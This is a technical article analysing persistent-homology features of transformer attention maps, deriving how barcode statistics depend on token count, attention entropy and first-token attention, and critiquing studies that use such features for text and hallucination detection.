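# Do topological features of attention add information beyond sequence length and simple attention statistics?

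## Attention graphs, barcodes and the question of added information

Topological features of attention are numbers that describe the pattern of connections between the words of a text inside a language model. Researchers compute them by applying persistent homology, a mathematical method that records the connected pieces and holes of a data set at every scale, to the attention weights of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues say they were the first to apply the method to attention maps. Their paper, *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2021), uses it to tell machine-written text from human writing. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) applies it to grammatical acceptability, and *Vulnerability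 Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (Snopov and Golubinsky, 2024) uses it to detect security flaws in source code. *HalluZig* (2026) applies it to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

Many of these numbers also change when the text gets longer, attention becomes more concentrated, or a larger share of attention falls on the first token. A classifier that uses them may therefore succeed for reasons that have little to do with topology. Following the steps from the attention weights to the features helps show what information the features could add beyond these simpler quantities.

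### From text to attention map

A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a vector of numbers for each. In every layer, several attention heads update these vectors by mixing information between tokens. In the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It takes the dot product of token i's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of the key's dimension d, and applies the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

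a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

The head's output for token i is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these shares. The share a_ij is therefore the weight of token j in the next representation of token i, as Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues point out in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). For a text of n tokens, the shares form an n × n matrix A, the head's attention map, in which each row sums to 1. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 such maps for every text.

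BERT, the model in most of the early topological studies, has bidirectional attention, so any token can attend to any other, before or after it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the model, also adds a special classification token at the front of every input and separator tokens to mark off its parts. GPT-style models have causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A mask enforces this by setting every score that points to a later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns it into a share of exactly zero. All entries above the diagonal of the attention map are therefore zero, and the first token always gives all its attention to itself.

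### From attention map to attention graph

Persistent homology needs one distance for each pair of tokens, but an attention map has two numbers per pair, a_ij and a_ji. Cherniavskii and colleagues therefore build an attention graph, in which the vertices are tokens and the edge between i and j has distance 1 − max(a_ij, a_ji). Two tokens are close if at least one attends strongly to the other. The graph leaves out the attention a token gives to itself.

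Attention graphs can be built in other ways, and a result for one construction may not hold for another. Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, tried the minimum, the product and the mean of the two shares as well as the maximum. AlMarri (2026), in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, uses the mean. *What are you sinking?* (2025) subtracts the whole attention matrix from 1. *HalluZig* averages the heads of a layer and keeps only the largest weights as edges.

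The effects of this choice on causal maps follow from arithmetic, not from a published experiment. One of the two weights between any pair of tokens is always zero, so the minimum and the product are zero too. Every distance then equals 1, and the graph contains no information about attention. The mean halves each weight, which changes a distance d to (1 + d)/2 but preserves the order of the edges. The maximum keeps every weight between different tokens in a causal map, but in BERT it discards the weaker direction of every pair.

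### Two barcodes by hand

Barcodes build on clustering. Mémoli and Singhal (2019), in *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces*, start with three points whose pairwise distances are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Below a scale of 0.4, each point is its own cluster. Two of them merge at 0.4, and the third joins at 0.6. Nothing changes at 0.7, because the two points separated by that distance are already in the same cluster. Persistent homology records the scale of each merger and also tracks loops.

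A filtration of an attention graph is the sequence of growing graphs produced by raising a distance threshold from 0 to 1 and adding each edge when the threshold reaches its distance. Two invented causal maps of four tokens, written without the zeros above the diagonal, show the procedure. The "loop-free map" has the rows (1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1). The "ring map" has the rows (1), (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05). Their edges are as follows.

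| Pair of tokens | Loop-free map: attention | Loop-free map: distance | Ring map: attention | Ring map: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1–3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2–3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1–4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2–4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3–4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

In the loop-free map, all four tokens are separate at threshold 0. Edge 1–2 joins the first pair at 0.2, and edges 1–3 and 3–4 attach the other two tokens at 0.4. Each merger ends one component, whose bar runs from 0 to the threshold of the merger. H0, the part of the barcode that records components, therefore has finite bars of length 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Another bar never ends because one component always remains, and Kushnareva and colleagues ignore that bar.

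The edges 1–2, 1–3 and 3–4 form the maximum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 edges that connects all tokens with the greatest total attention. This holds in general, because repeatedly adding the shortest edge that joins two separate components is Kruskal's 1956 algorithm for building such a tree. *Graphical Model-based Inference on Persistent Homology* (2025) matches every finite H0 bar to one edge of the tree. In this example, the tree's attention weights sum to 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.0, so the lengths of the three bars sum to 3 − 2.0 = 1.0.

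Each edge outside the tree joins tokens that are already connected through other edges, so it closes a loop. H1, the part of the barcode that records loops, depends on a convention about triangles. Kushnareva and colleagues and Cherniavskii and colleagues both used Ripser++, a program that Zhang, Xiao and Wang (2020) describe in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes*. It follows the Vietoris–Rips rule that three tokens become a filled triangle, which has no hole, as soon as all three of their edges are present. In the loop-free map, edge 2–3 appears at 0.7 and immediately completes the triangle 1–2–3. Edge 1–4 does the same for the triangle 1–3–4 at 0.8, and edge 2–4 closes only filled triangles at 0.9. No loop lasts for any positive length, so H1 is empty.

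In the ring map, by contrast, the H0 bars have lengths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.55, because token 4 joins only when edges 1–4 and 3–4 arrive at 0.55. Either edge alone would attach token 4, so the second closes a ring through 1, 2, 3 and 4. Since neither 1–3 nor 2–4 is present yet, the ring contains no filled triangle. The loop persists until 0.9, when edge 1–3 splits it into two triangles that fill immediately. H1 therefore has one bar of length 0.35, from its birth at 0.55 to its death at 0.9. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with the corners of a unit square, where the loop appears at the side length, 1, and disappears at the diagonal length, √2. The ring map has a loop because token 4 divides its attention between tokens 1 and 3, which have little attention between them.

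The "distances" in an attention graph can violate the triangle inequality. In the loop-free map, the distance from token 2 to token 3 is 0.7, but the path through token 1 is only 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. No set of points in Euclidean space can have such distances, so Snopov and Golubinsky's statement that a symmetric attention matrix can be interpreted as the distances of a Euclidean point cloud is not true in general. The barcode is still well defined because, as AlMarri notes, the filtration does not require the triangle inequality.

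### The usual features

The number of bars in a barcode varies from text to text, but a classifier needs a fixed number of inputs. Kushnareva and colleagues summarise H0 and H1 by the sum, mean and variance of the bar lengths, the number of bars, the number with a birth or death above or below some threshold, the birth or death of the longest finite bar, and the persistence entropy. Persistence entropy is −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is the length of bar i divided by the total length of all bars, and it is largest when all bars are equally long. Snopov and Golubinsky use only the mean, variance, maximum, number and entropy. Perez and Reinauer instead convert the barcode into a small image with a blurred spot for each bar.

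Another group of features comes from graphs at fixed thresholds. Kushnareva and colleagues keep only the edges whose attention reaches a given cutoff, then count the connected components and independent loops (the Betti numbers β0 and β1). They also count edges and, in the directed version of the graph, strongly connected components and directed cycles. A last group measures how far a thresholded map is from one of the patterns that Clark and colleagues found in BERT, such as attention to the previous token, the next token, the separator or punctuation. If E is the set of edges in the map and E′ the set in the ideal pattern, the distance is √(n / (|E| + |E′|)), where n is the number of edges that occur in only one of the two sets. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two share no edge.

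How much of this is homology? The pattern distances and edge counts are not homological in any sense. The H0 features are, by definition, but each of them is also a statistic of the edge lengths in a spanning tree, and one could compute them without ever mentioning topology. β1 at a fixed threshold is a similar case. Kushnareva and colleagues define it on the graph without filled triangles, where it equals the cycle rank:

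β1 = edges − vertices + components

The number of independent cycles in an attention graph can therefore be calculated from its numbers of vertices, edges and connected components. The H1 bars from Ripser++ are computed on a Vietoris–Rips complex, in which triangles are filled in. They are the only features on the usual list for which homology provides information that simple counting cannot.

The two notions of a loop give different results on the toy maps. At an attention cutoff of 0.25, each map has four tokens, four edges and one component, hence a cycle rank of 1, but only the ring map has an H1 bar. The other map's only loop at this cutoff is the triangle 1–2–3, which is filled in. Perez and Reinauer make the same distinction between their "Ordinary" filtration, in which loops never die and the software sets their death to 1.0 for convenience, and their "MultiDim" filtration, in which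 triangles are filled in. If a study reports "loops" or "β1" without saying which notion it uses, it is unclear what was measured.

### The simple baselines

Four quantities that need no filtration serve as baselines for these features. Token count is the number n of tokens in the map. Attention entropy is −Σ_j a_ij ln a_ij for row i, usually averaged over rows; it is zero when all of a token's attention goes to one token and highest when the attention is spread evenly. The row maximum is the largest share of attention that a token gives to any one other token. AlMarri's version also includes the share a token gives itself, which matters for heads with strong self-attention. First-token mass and separator mass are the average shares that go to the first token and to a separator.

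The list includes attention to separators and to the first token because both can receive a large share of attention. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. Most of their segments were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, so an even spread would have given the two together only about 1/64. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently receives the maximum attention in 98% of heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) leaves out the first row of causal maps, since the first token can attend only to itself and would inflate the average.

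The values for the two toy maps follow. Entropies are in nats, and the row maximum and first-token mass exclude the first row.

| Quantity | Type | Loop-free map | Ring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 sum | homological, from the spanning tree | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| H0 mean | homological, from the spanning tree | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| H0 variance | homological, from the spanning tree | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| H0 persistence entropy | homological, from the spanning tree | 1.05 | 0.87 |
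| H1 bars | homological, with filled triangles | none | one, of length 0.35 |
| Cycle rank at cutoff 0.25 | graph count | 1 | 1 |
| Distance to first-token pattern at cutoff 0.25 | graph comparison | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Token count | simple baseline | 4 | 4 |
| Attention entropy, mean | simple baseline | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Row maximum, mean | simple baseline | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| First-token mass | simple baseline | 0.53 | 0.48 |

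The H1 bar separates the two maps, but so do attention entropy, the row maximum and first-token mass. If one map came from a human-written text and the other from a machine-written one, we could not tell from this table whether the loop added information beyond these simpler statistics.

### Predicting, beating and adding

Three claims about a topological feature are easily confused. It predicts a label if a classifier using it alone does better than chance. It beats a baseline if that classifier scores higher than one using simple quantities such as token count and attention entropy. It adds to the baseline if a classifier using both sets of inputs scores higher than one using only the simple quantities, and the added information is the size of this improvement. In the notation of information theory, with Y for the label, S for the simple quantities and T for the topological features, prediction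 requires I(Y; T) > 0, and addition requires I(Y; T | S) > 0, which means that T provides information about Y even when S is known.

A feature can predict well without adding information beyond sequence length. If the machine-written texts in a data set happen to be shorter, any feature that grows with length will distinguish them. A feature that performs worse than a baseline overall may still add information, because it may identify cases that the baseline misses. AlMarri compares H0 features with attention statistics but does not test the two together, so the comparison cannot show whether the H0 features add anything.

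With ideal classifiers, T beating S would show that T adds information beyond S, because a classifier given both could ignore S and do as well as T alone. Real comparisons fall short of this in two ways. First, Kushnareva and colleagues, Cherniavskii and colleagues, and AlMarri all use logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight, so a topological feature can beat token count just by being a nonlinear function of token count that suits the classifier better. Second, the baseline may include too few statistics, since a feature that beats length may not beat attention entropy.

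Claims about what happens inside the model are common in this literature, and they need more support than successful prediction, though prediction may be all that matters to someone who only wants a working detector. Kushnareva and colleagues interpret their features as characteristics of "semantic evolution processes in the attention heads", with long bars for stable processes and short ones for noise, and Snopov and Golubinsky adopt the same reading. If token count explains the prediction, the finding is about the text and could have been made by counting tokens without running the model. If attention entropy or first-token mass explains it, the finding is about the model, but only about how widely attention spreads or how much of it one position receives. The barcode would then be an indirect measure of those simpler properties. In the loop-free map, for instance, the H0 bars are exactly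 1 minus the row maxima.

Topological features provide evidence about how attention is arranged between tokens only if they add information beyond sequence length and simple attention statistics combined. Even then, the evidence would only show a correlation. The loops in a head could track the label without the model using them, which is why AlMarri asks for separate assessments of predictive performance and explanatory faithfulness.

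## How token count enters each persistence feature

The two toy maps had four tokens each, so token count could not distinguish them. Real texts differ in length, which changes the size of the attention graph and the value of almost every feature. Some features are equivalent to the token count. Others grow in proportion to it, its logarithm or its square, and several still vary with length after the usual correction. Most of the derivations below are original, and those already published are marked with the paper's name.

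### Features that equal the token count

Joining n separate tokens into one component takes n − 1 mergers, so there are always n − 1 finite H0 bars, as Cherniavskii et al. and AlMarri both point out. The attention weights determine only how long the bars are. Kushnareva et al. and Snopov and Golubinsky give their classifiers the number of bars as a feature, but for H0 this number only measures sequence length.

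The token count n also affects the graph features. When the cutoff is above every attention weight, each token is its own component, so β0 equals n. A strongly connected component is a group of tokens in which each token can reach every other along directed edges. In a causal map, all edges between different tokens point the same way through the text, so a path that leaves a token cannot return to it. Each token is therefore its own strongly connected component, and the number of these components equals n at every cutoff.

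Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, estimate how likely a BERT classifier is to be wrong. The first topological feature they list is the number of vertices in the attention graph. Each vertex is a token, so all 144 heads should give the same number for a given text. They rank the 144 copies by Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, and find that copies from the last layer matter most. They tentatively attribute this to fine-tuning. But identical copies contain the same information about a text, so either the ranking reflects an arbitrary division of credit, or the program counts only tokens that still have an edge, which is not the feature the paper describes.

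Cherniavskii and colleagues also used Shapley values, after compressing their features into principal components, which are weighted combinations of correlated features. The component representing features equal to the number of tokens ranks sixth in influence on their grammar classifier, with a mean absolute Shapley value of 0.27. The leading component scores 3.18 and mainly contains average vertex degree, edges and connected components from the last layer. Those features also depend on the number of tokens, so the length component's value does not measure the whole contribution of length. However, principal components are uncorrelated in the training data, so the leading one should have little linear relationship with length.

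Removing the explicit counts does not remove the information. AlMarri shows that the H0 sum and the H0 mean together determine the token count:

n = 1 + H0 sum / H0 mean

A logistic regression cannot divide one input by another, so it may not use their ratio. A neural network or an ensemble of decision trees can approximate that ratio.

### The H0 sum and the H0 mean

The bars of the loop-free map summed to 3 − 2.0. For n tokens, the same calculation gives

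H0 sum = (n − 1) − M

where M is the total attention on the maximum spanning tree. Kushnareva and colleagues give the sum as 128 − M for texts of 128 tokens. The constant should be 127 if they leave out the infinite bar, though this makes no difference when all texts have the same length.

Dividing the H0 sum by n − 1 gives the H0 mean, 1 − M/(n − 1), which Cherniavskii and colleagues call the "normalized version" of the sum. This may not remove the effect of length, because the average weight in the tree, M/(n − 1), may still depend on n. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, and a longer text spreads that total over more tokens.

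An attention map without any content makes this visible. Suppose that every token spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to. In a causal map, token i then gives 1/i to itself and to each earlier token. Kruskal's algorithm first joins tokens 1 and 2 at weight 1/2, then attaches token 3 at weight 1/3, and so on until token n joins at 1/n. Therefore

M = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

H0 mean = 1 − (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/(n − 1)

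With uniform causal attention, the H0 mean rises from 0.786 at 10 tokens to 0.958 at 100 and 0.994 at 1,000, even though the words have no effect on the attention. In a bidirectional map, every weight is 1/n and every bar has length 1 − 1/n, as AlMarri also derives. The H0 mean is then 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 at the same lengths, and it gives the token count without the sum, since n = 1/(1 − H0 mean).

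The other features of the even causal map change with length in various ways. The lower rows use an attention weight cutoff of 0.1.

| Feature of the even causal map | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 sum | 7.07 | 94.81 | 992.51 |
| H0 sum divided by n | 0.707 | 0.948 | 0.993 |
| H0 mean | 0.786 | 0.958 | 0.994 |
| H0 variance | 0.0151 | 0.0046 | 0.0006 |
| Longest finite H0 bar | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
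| H0 persistence entropy | 2.18 | 4.59 | 6.91 |
| Number of H1 bars | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edges at cutoff | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Edges at cutoff, divided by n | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Components at cutoff | 1 | 91 | 991 |
| Cycle rank at cutoff | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Distance to first-token pattern at cutoff | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The H0 means at 100 and 1,000 tokens differ by less than 0.04, but a classifier can still use a small difference if it is large relative to the other variation in the feature. AlMarri, for example, standardises every feature to unit variance, so the absolute size of the difference doesn't matter. Length has the largest effect in short texts. AlMarri's training sentences have 4 to 47 tokens, and even bidirectional attention would give them H0 means between 0.75 and 0.98.

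Dividing by a token count is still a common way to correct for length. *CodeTD* (2026), a method for detecting errors in machine-written code, divides its topological features by the number of prompt or generated tokens "to ensure scale invariance". This works only if the feature is proportional to the count. In the even causal map, the H0 sum per token still rises from 0.71 to 0.95 between 10 and 100 tokens. The number of edges at a cutoff of 0.1 stays at 45, so dividing it by n introduces a dependence on length. These figures do not apply to *CodeTD*'s features, which compare two groups of tokens, but those features must also be proportional to the count for the division to work.

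*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) summarises the scores in each head by their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, because the number of edge-level features would vary with sentence length. Percentiles keep the number of features fixed, but their values can still change with token count. For example, the median H0 bar length for the even causal map rises from 0.833 at 10 tokens to 0.980 at 100.

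A length correction that works for one head can fail for another. In a causal head where every token after the first gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token, M is 0.9(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 removes the effect of length, and the H0 mean is 0.1 for any text. For the even map, dividing M by 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n gives 1 at every length, but the same correction applied to the previous-token head gives 4.2 at 10 tokens and 21.3 at 100. Since a model can contain both kinds of head, a study needs token count as a separate baseline even if it normalises its features.

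### How close real heads come to even attention

No trained model spreads all its attention evenly, so the relevance of the even map depends on how far real heads depart from it. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that long inputs push softmax attention towards evenness. Let δ be the spread between the highest and lowest score, or logit, that enters the softmax. The largest possible share arises when one token has the highest score and all others have the lowest, and the smallest share arises in the opposite case. Every share in a row of n tokens therefore satisfies

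e^(−δ)/n ≤ a_ij ≤ e^δ/n

If δ stays bounded as the text grows, every share must shrink in proportion to 1/n. Veličković and colleagues show that δ is bounded in any transformer with a finite vocabulary. For a bidirectional head, the inequality carries over to the barcode:

1 − e^δ/n ≤ H0 mean ≤ 1 − e^(−δ)/n

The H0 mean of every such head approaches 1 as n grows, but sometimes very slowly. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread δ in two versions of Google's Gemma model on about 4,000 tokens of code, and found an average of 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. At a spread of 5.69, a bidirectional head reading 4,000 tokens could give no token more than 7.4% of its attention, so its H0 mean would be at least 0.926. Gemma's attention is causal, and early tokens have few others to attend to, so the same spread guarantees an H0 mean of only about 0.73. The widest spread in the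 2B model was 14.78, which gives no useful bound for texts shorter than 2.6 million tokens. The narrowest in the 7B model was 0.09, which keeps every token's share of attention within 10% of an even split.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that softmax can hold a fixed share of attention on a few tokens only if their logits exceed the others by a gap that grows with log n. For one token to get half the attention when all the others have equal logits, its logit must be higher by ln(n − 1), which is 2.2 at 10 tokens and 6.9 at 1,000. The paper also studies α-entmax, an alternative to softmax that can give tokens exactly zero attention. With a large enough gap, α-entmax keeps a constant share on the chosen tokens at any length. An H0 mean could therefore depend on length differently in two models that differ only in whether they use softmax or α-entmax.

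Measurements on GPT-2 are consistent with the theory. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) extracted attention maps for passages of *War and Peace* with up to 1,024 tokens. Heads could separate only about 6% of a passage's tokens before attention behaved as if its weights were uniform. Uniform attention is therefore a reasonable first approximation for diffuse heads on long texts, but a poor one for heads that concentrate on a single token.

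### Variance, extremes and entropy

The H0 variance of an even bidirectional map is zero at every length because all bars are equal. In the even causal map, it falls from 0.0151 at 10 tokens to 0.0006 at 1,000, because the few long-range differences among early tokens contribute less to the variance as the text gets longer. A classifier could therefore treat low variance as a sign of a stable attention pattern when the text is just long.

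The longest finite bar also tends to grow with text length because a longer text has more chances to produce an extreme bar, even if attention does not become more diffuse. Suppose bar lengths were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for all texts. The expected maximum of n − 1 bars would be 1 − 1/n, which rises from 0.9 at 10 tokens to 0.99 at 100. The expected H0 mean would be 0.5 at every length, but its standard deviation would fall from 0.096 at 10 tokens to 0.029 at 100, so an unusually high or low mean would still suggest a short text.

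Persistence entropy depends on length through the number of bars. *Persistent Entropy for Separating Topological Features from Noise in Vietoris-Rips Complexes* (2017) gives its range as 0 to the logarithm of the number of bars. For H0, the maximum is ln(n − 1), which is 2.20, 4.60 and 6.91 at 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens. AlMarri notes that evenly spread bidirectional attention reaches this maximum exactly. Evenly spread causal attention comes within 0.02 of it at all three lengths, so its persistence entropy is close to the logarithm of the token count.

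Dividing the entropy by ln(n − 1) confines it to the range from 0 to 1 but leaves some dependence on length. If half of the bars have equal length and the other half have length zero, the entropy is ln((n − 1)/2). The divided entropy is then 0.70 at 11 tokens and 0.85 at 101, although the proportion of zero-length bars is the same. Subtracting the entropy from ln(n − 1) works better in this example, giving ln 2, or 0.69, at both lengths. Kushnareva and colleagues, Snopov and Golubinsky, and AlMarri all define the feature without either correction.

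### Edges and cycles at a cutoff

Graph features depend on how a study chooses which edges to keep. With a fixed attention cutoff t, each row can have at most 1/t weights that reach the cutoff, because the weights in a row sum to 1. A graph of n tokens can therefore have at most n/t edges. At a cutoff of 0.1, a text of 100 tokens can have at most 1,000 edges among its 4,950 pairs. The cycle rank cannot exceed the number of edges, so it also grows at most linearly with token count.

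The counts can change with length in ways that dividing by n would not correct. In an even bidirectional map of 10 tokens, every weight is 0.1, all 45 edges survive the cutoff, and the cycle rank is 45 − 10 + 1 = 36. With one more token, every weight drops to 0.091 and the graph loses all its edges. In the even causal map, the first 10 tokens keep their 45 edges as the input grows, and each further token adds an isolated component. The distance from this map to an attention pattern is normalised, but it also rises with n, because each new token adds an edge to the pattern but not to the map.

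The number of simple directed cycles, another of the usual features, can grow much faster with token count. A complete directed graph has 84 of them at 5 tokens and 1,112,073 at 10. Cherniavskii and colleagues stop searching after a preset number of cycles, so all graphs that reach the limit get the same count. The only directed cycles in causal maps are tokens attending to themselves.

A study can also keep a fixed percentage of the strongest weights, as *HalluZig* does to reduce the influence of weak attention. The number of edges then follows from the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. If 10% of the causal pairs remain, the graph has 0.05n(n − 1) edges, and the identity for the cycle rank gives

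β1 = 0.05n(n − 1) − n + components

The first two terms depend only on length. The number of components depends on the attention, but it is also limited because the edges require a minimum number of tokens to connect.

| Tokens | Causal pairs | Edges kept | Edges minus tokens | Possible cycle ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 122 | 72 | 73 to 106 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 | 395 | 396 to 464 |
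| 200 | 19,900 | 1,990 | 1,790 | 1,791 to 1,927 |

The ranges do not overlap, so the cycle rank alone identifies which of the three lengths a text has, whatever its attention looks like. Even after dividing by n, the cycle rank still grows roughly in proportion to n, from about 1.5 at 50 tokens to about 9 at 200. If the percentage refers to all n² entries of the map, the number of edges roughly doubles, but the growth is still quadratic.

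Keeping a fixed percentage of edges also admits weaker edges as the text gets longer. In a causal map, tokens give a total attention of at most n − 1 to earlier tokens, so the weakest of 0.05n(n − 1) edges can have a weight of at most 20/n. This limit is 0.4 at 50 tokens and 0.02 at 1,000. *HalluZig* builds its zigzag features, which track loops across layers, on graphs of this kind.

### H1 bars

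H1 is harder to predict from length than the other features, because filled triangles remove most of the cycles that the cycle rank counts. Uniform attention produces no H1 bars at any length. With bidirectional attention, all edges and triangles appear at once. With causal attention, the tokens already in the graph always form a complete graph, in which every triangle is filled.

Other simple patterns produce a very large number of bars. In one such causal map, each token in the first half of a text attends only to itself, and each token in the second half spreads its attention evenly over the first half. Pairs across the halves have weight 2/n, and pairs within a half have weight 0. All the edges between the halves therefore appear together at distance 1 − 2/n. They form no triangles, so they create (n/2 − 1)² independent loops, which persist until distance 1. A 10-token text has 16 bars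 of length 0.2, for an H1 sum of 3.2, while a 100-token text has 2,401 bars of length 0.02, for a sum of 48. A softmax head can only approximate this map, because it gives every permitted token some attention.

The two texts distribute attention by the same rule, but the number of bars rises 150-fold and their mean length falls to a tenth. Taking the mean instead of the sum therefore reverses the effect of token count but does not remove it. The number of H1 bars is at most (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, the cycle rank of a complete graph, so it grows at most quadratically. Within that limit, the count depends on how attention is arranged, which makes H1 the most plausible source of information beyond token count, but only if a study compares texts with similar token counts.

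### Whole attention maps as points

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) uses whole attention maps instead of tokens as the points. It flattens the n × n map of every head in a model's last 15 layers into a vector of n² numbers, then builds a Vietoris–Rips filtration from the Euclidean distances between these vectors. The number of points is 15 times the number of heads per layer, so a model with 32 heads per layer has 480 points and 479 finite H0 bars for every response, regardless of its length.

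Token count affects persistence features computed from distances between attention maps, because the maximum distance grows with the number of tokens. The squared distance between two rows of attention shares is at most 2, which occurs when each row has all its attention on a different token. For maps with n rows, the maximum distance is therefore √(2n), or 4.5 at 10 tokens, 14.1 at 100 and 44.7 at 1,000. Simple heads can come close to this limit. If one causal head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token, their maps are identical in the first two rows and completely different in all others. Their distance is √(2(n − 2)), which is 4.0 at 10 tokens and 14.0 at 100.

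Dividing by √n would correct the distance between these two heads but overcorrect it for other pairs. If two bidirectional heads each have a logit spread of at most δ, the distance between them is at most √(2e^δ) at any length, so dividing by √n would shrink it towards zero as the text grows. Mason and Anand's construction does not correct for length.

They report the H0 sum, which they call fragmentation, for four kinds of question. It averages 2.3 for common facts, 2.8 for true but implausible facts, 8.1 for plausible fabrications and 12.4 for obvious ones. H1 lifetimes fall from 4.7 for common facts to 0.3 for obvious fabrications. They note that fabrications tend to be wordier, and although they balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect answers within each category, these figures compare different categories. Even so, uniformly stretched distances cannot explain the results. If all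 distances grew with √n, obvious fabrications would have to be about 29 times as long as common facts to account for the difference in fragmentation, and H1 lifetimes would have risen too.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Two points in Euclidean space cannot be further apart than the length of the path between them through the spanning tree, so no distance can exceed the H0 sum. Once the threshold reaches that sum, every triangle is filled and no loop can survive. A single loop therefore cannot last for 4.7 when the H0 sum is 2.3. The H1 figures may be totals over many loops, as the paper's definition of its loop measure suggests, or the two measures may use different units. Mason and Anand treat the analysis as an illustration and do not base their main claims on it.

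### Dependence on length, feature by feature

In the table below, M is the weight of the maximum spanning tree and t is an attention cutoff. "Even" means that attention is spread evenly over all permitted tokens.

| Feature | Dependence on n | Usual normalisation | What remains after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of finite H0 bars | Exactly n − 1 | None | The token count itself |
| Strongly connected components, causal map | Exactly n at every cutoff | None | The token count itself |
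| H0 sum | (n − 1) − M | Division by n − 1, which gives the H0 mean | 1 − 1/n for even bidirectional attention; 0.786 to 0.994 from 10 to 1,000 tokens for even causal attention |
| H0 variance | Falls towards 0 for even causal attention | None | The full dependence |
| Longest finite H0 bar | 1 − 1/n for even attention | None | The full dependence |
| H0 persistence entropy | At most ln(n − 1) | None | The full dependence; division by ln(n − 1) would fix only the range |
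| Components at a fixed cutoff | Between 1 and n | None | The full dependence |
| Edges at a fixed cutoff | At most n/t | Average degree, 2 × edges/n | A fall in proportion to 1/n if the number of edges is constant |
| Cycle rank at a fixed cutoff | At most linear growth | None | The full dependence |
| Edges and cycle rank at a fixed percentage of pairs | Roughly n² | None | The full dependence; division by n would leave roughly linear growth |
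| H1 sum | Zero for even attention; can grow in proportion to n | Mean bar length | Can fall in proportion to 1/n |
| Distance to an attention pattern | Always between 0 and 1 | Division by the number of edges, built into the definition | 0.83 to 0.99 from 10 to 1,000 tokens for the first-token pattern and even causal attention |
| H0 sum with whole maps as points | Fixed number of bars; lengths up to √(2n) | None | Growth with √n between sharply focused heads |

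## How attention entropy and first-token attention shape the barcode

At a fixed token count, the H0 mean depends only on M, the weight of the maximum spanning tree. In many heads, this tree consists of each token's strongest link, so each H0 bar has length 1 minus a row maximum. If the strongest links all go to the first token, that maximum is the share of attention a token gives to the first token. The derivations below are original unless a paper's name appears beside them.

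### The row-maximum identity

In a causal map, let r_i be the row maximum of token i. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so a text of n tokens has n − 1 row maxima, as many as it has finite H0 bars. If every row maximum is above 0.5, then

H0 mean = 1 − average row maximum

Each row sums to 1, so it can have only one share above 0.5. The graph therefore has exactly n − 1 edges stronger than 0.5, one for each token after the first. Each of these edges leads back to an earlier token, so following them from any token ends at the first. Since these n − 1 edges connect all n tokens, they form a tree. Kruskal's algorithm adds edges from strongest to weakest, so it adds all of these first and then has no tokens left to join. M is therefore the sum of the row maxima.

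The identity also holds for individual bars, whose lengths are 1 − r_2, 1 − r_3, …, 1 − r_n. The H0 variance, the longest bar and the persistence entropy are therefore also functions of the row maxima. A baseline that includes only the average row maximum can match the H0 mean but not the H0 variance. To test whether the H0 variance adds anything, a study would also have to include the variance of the row maxima in the baseline.

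The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the ring map, the last token gives no other token more than 0.45 of its attention, yet the bars are still 1 minus the row maxima. The bars also equal 1 minus the row maxima in uniform causal attention, where r_i is 1/i.

If every token after the first gives more than half its attention to the first token, then r_i is a_i1 and

H0 mean = 1 − first-token mass

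where the mass leaves out the first row.

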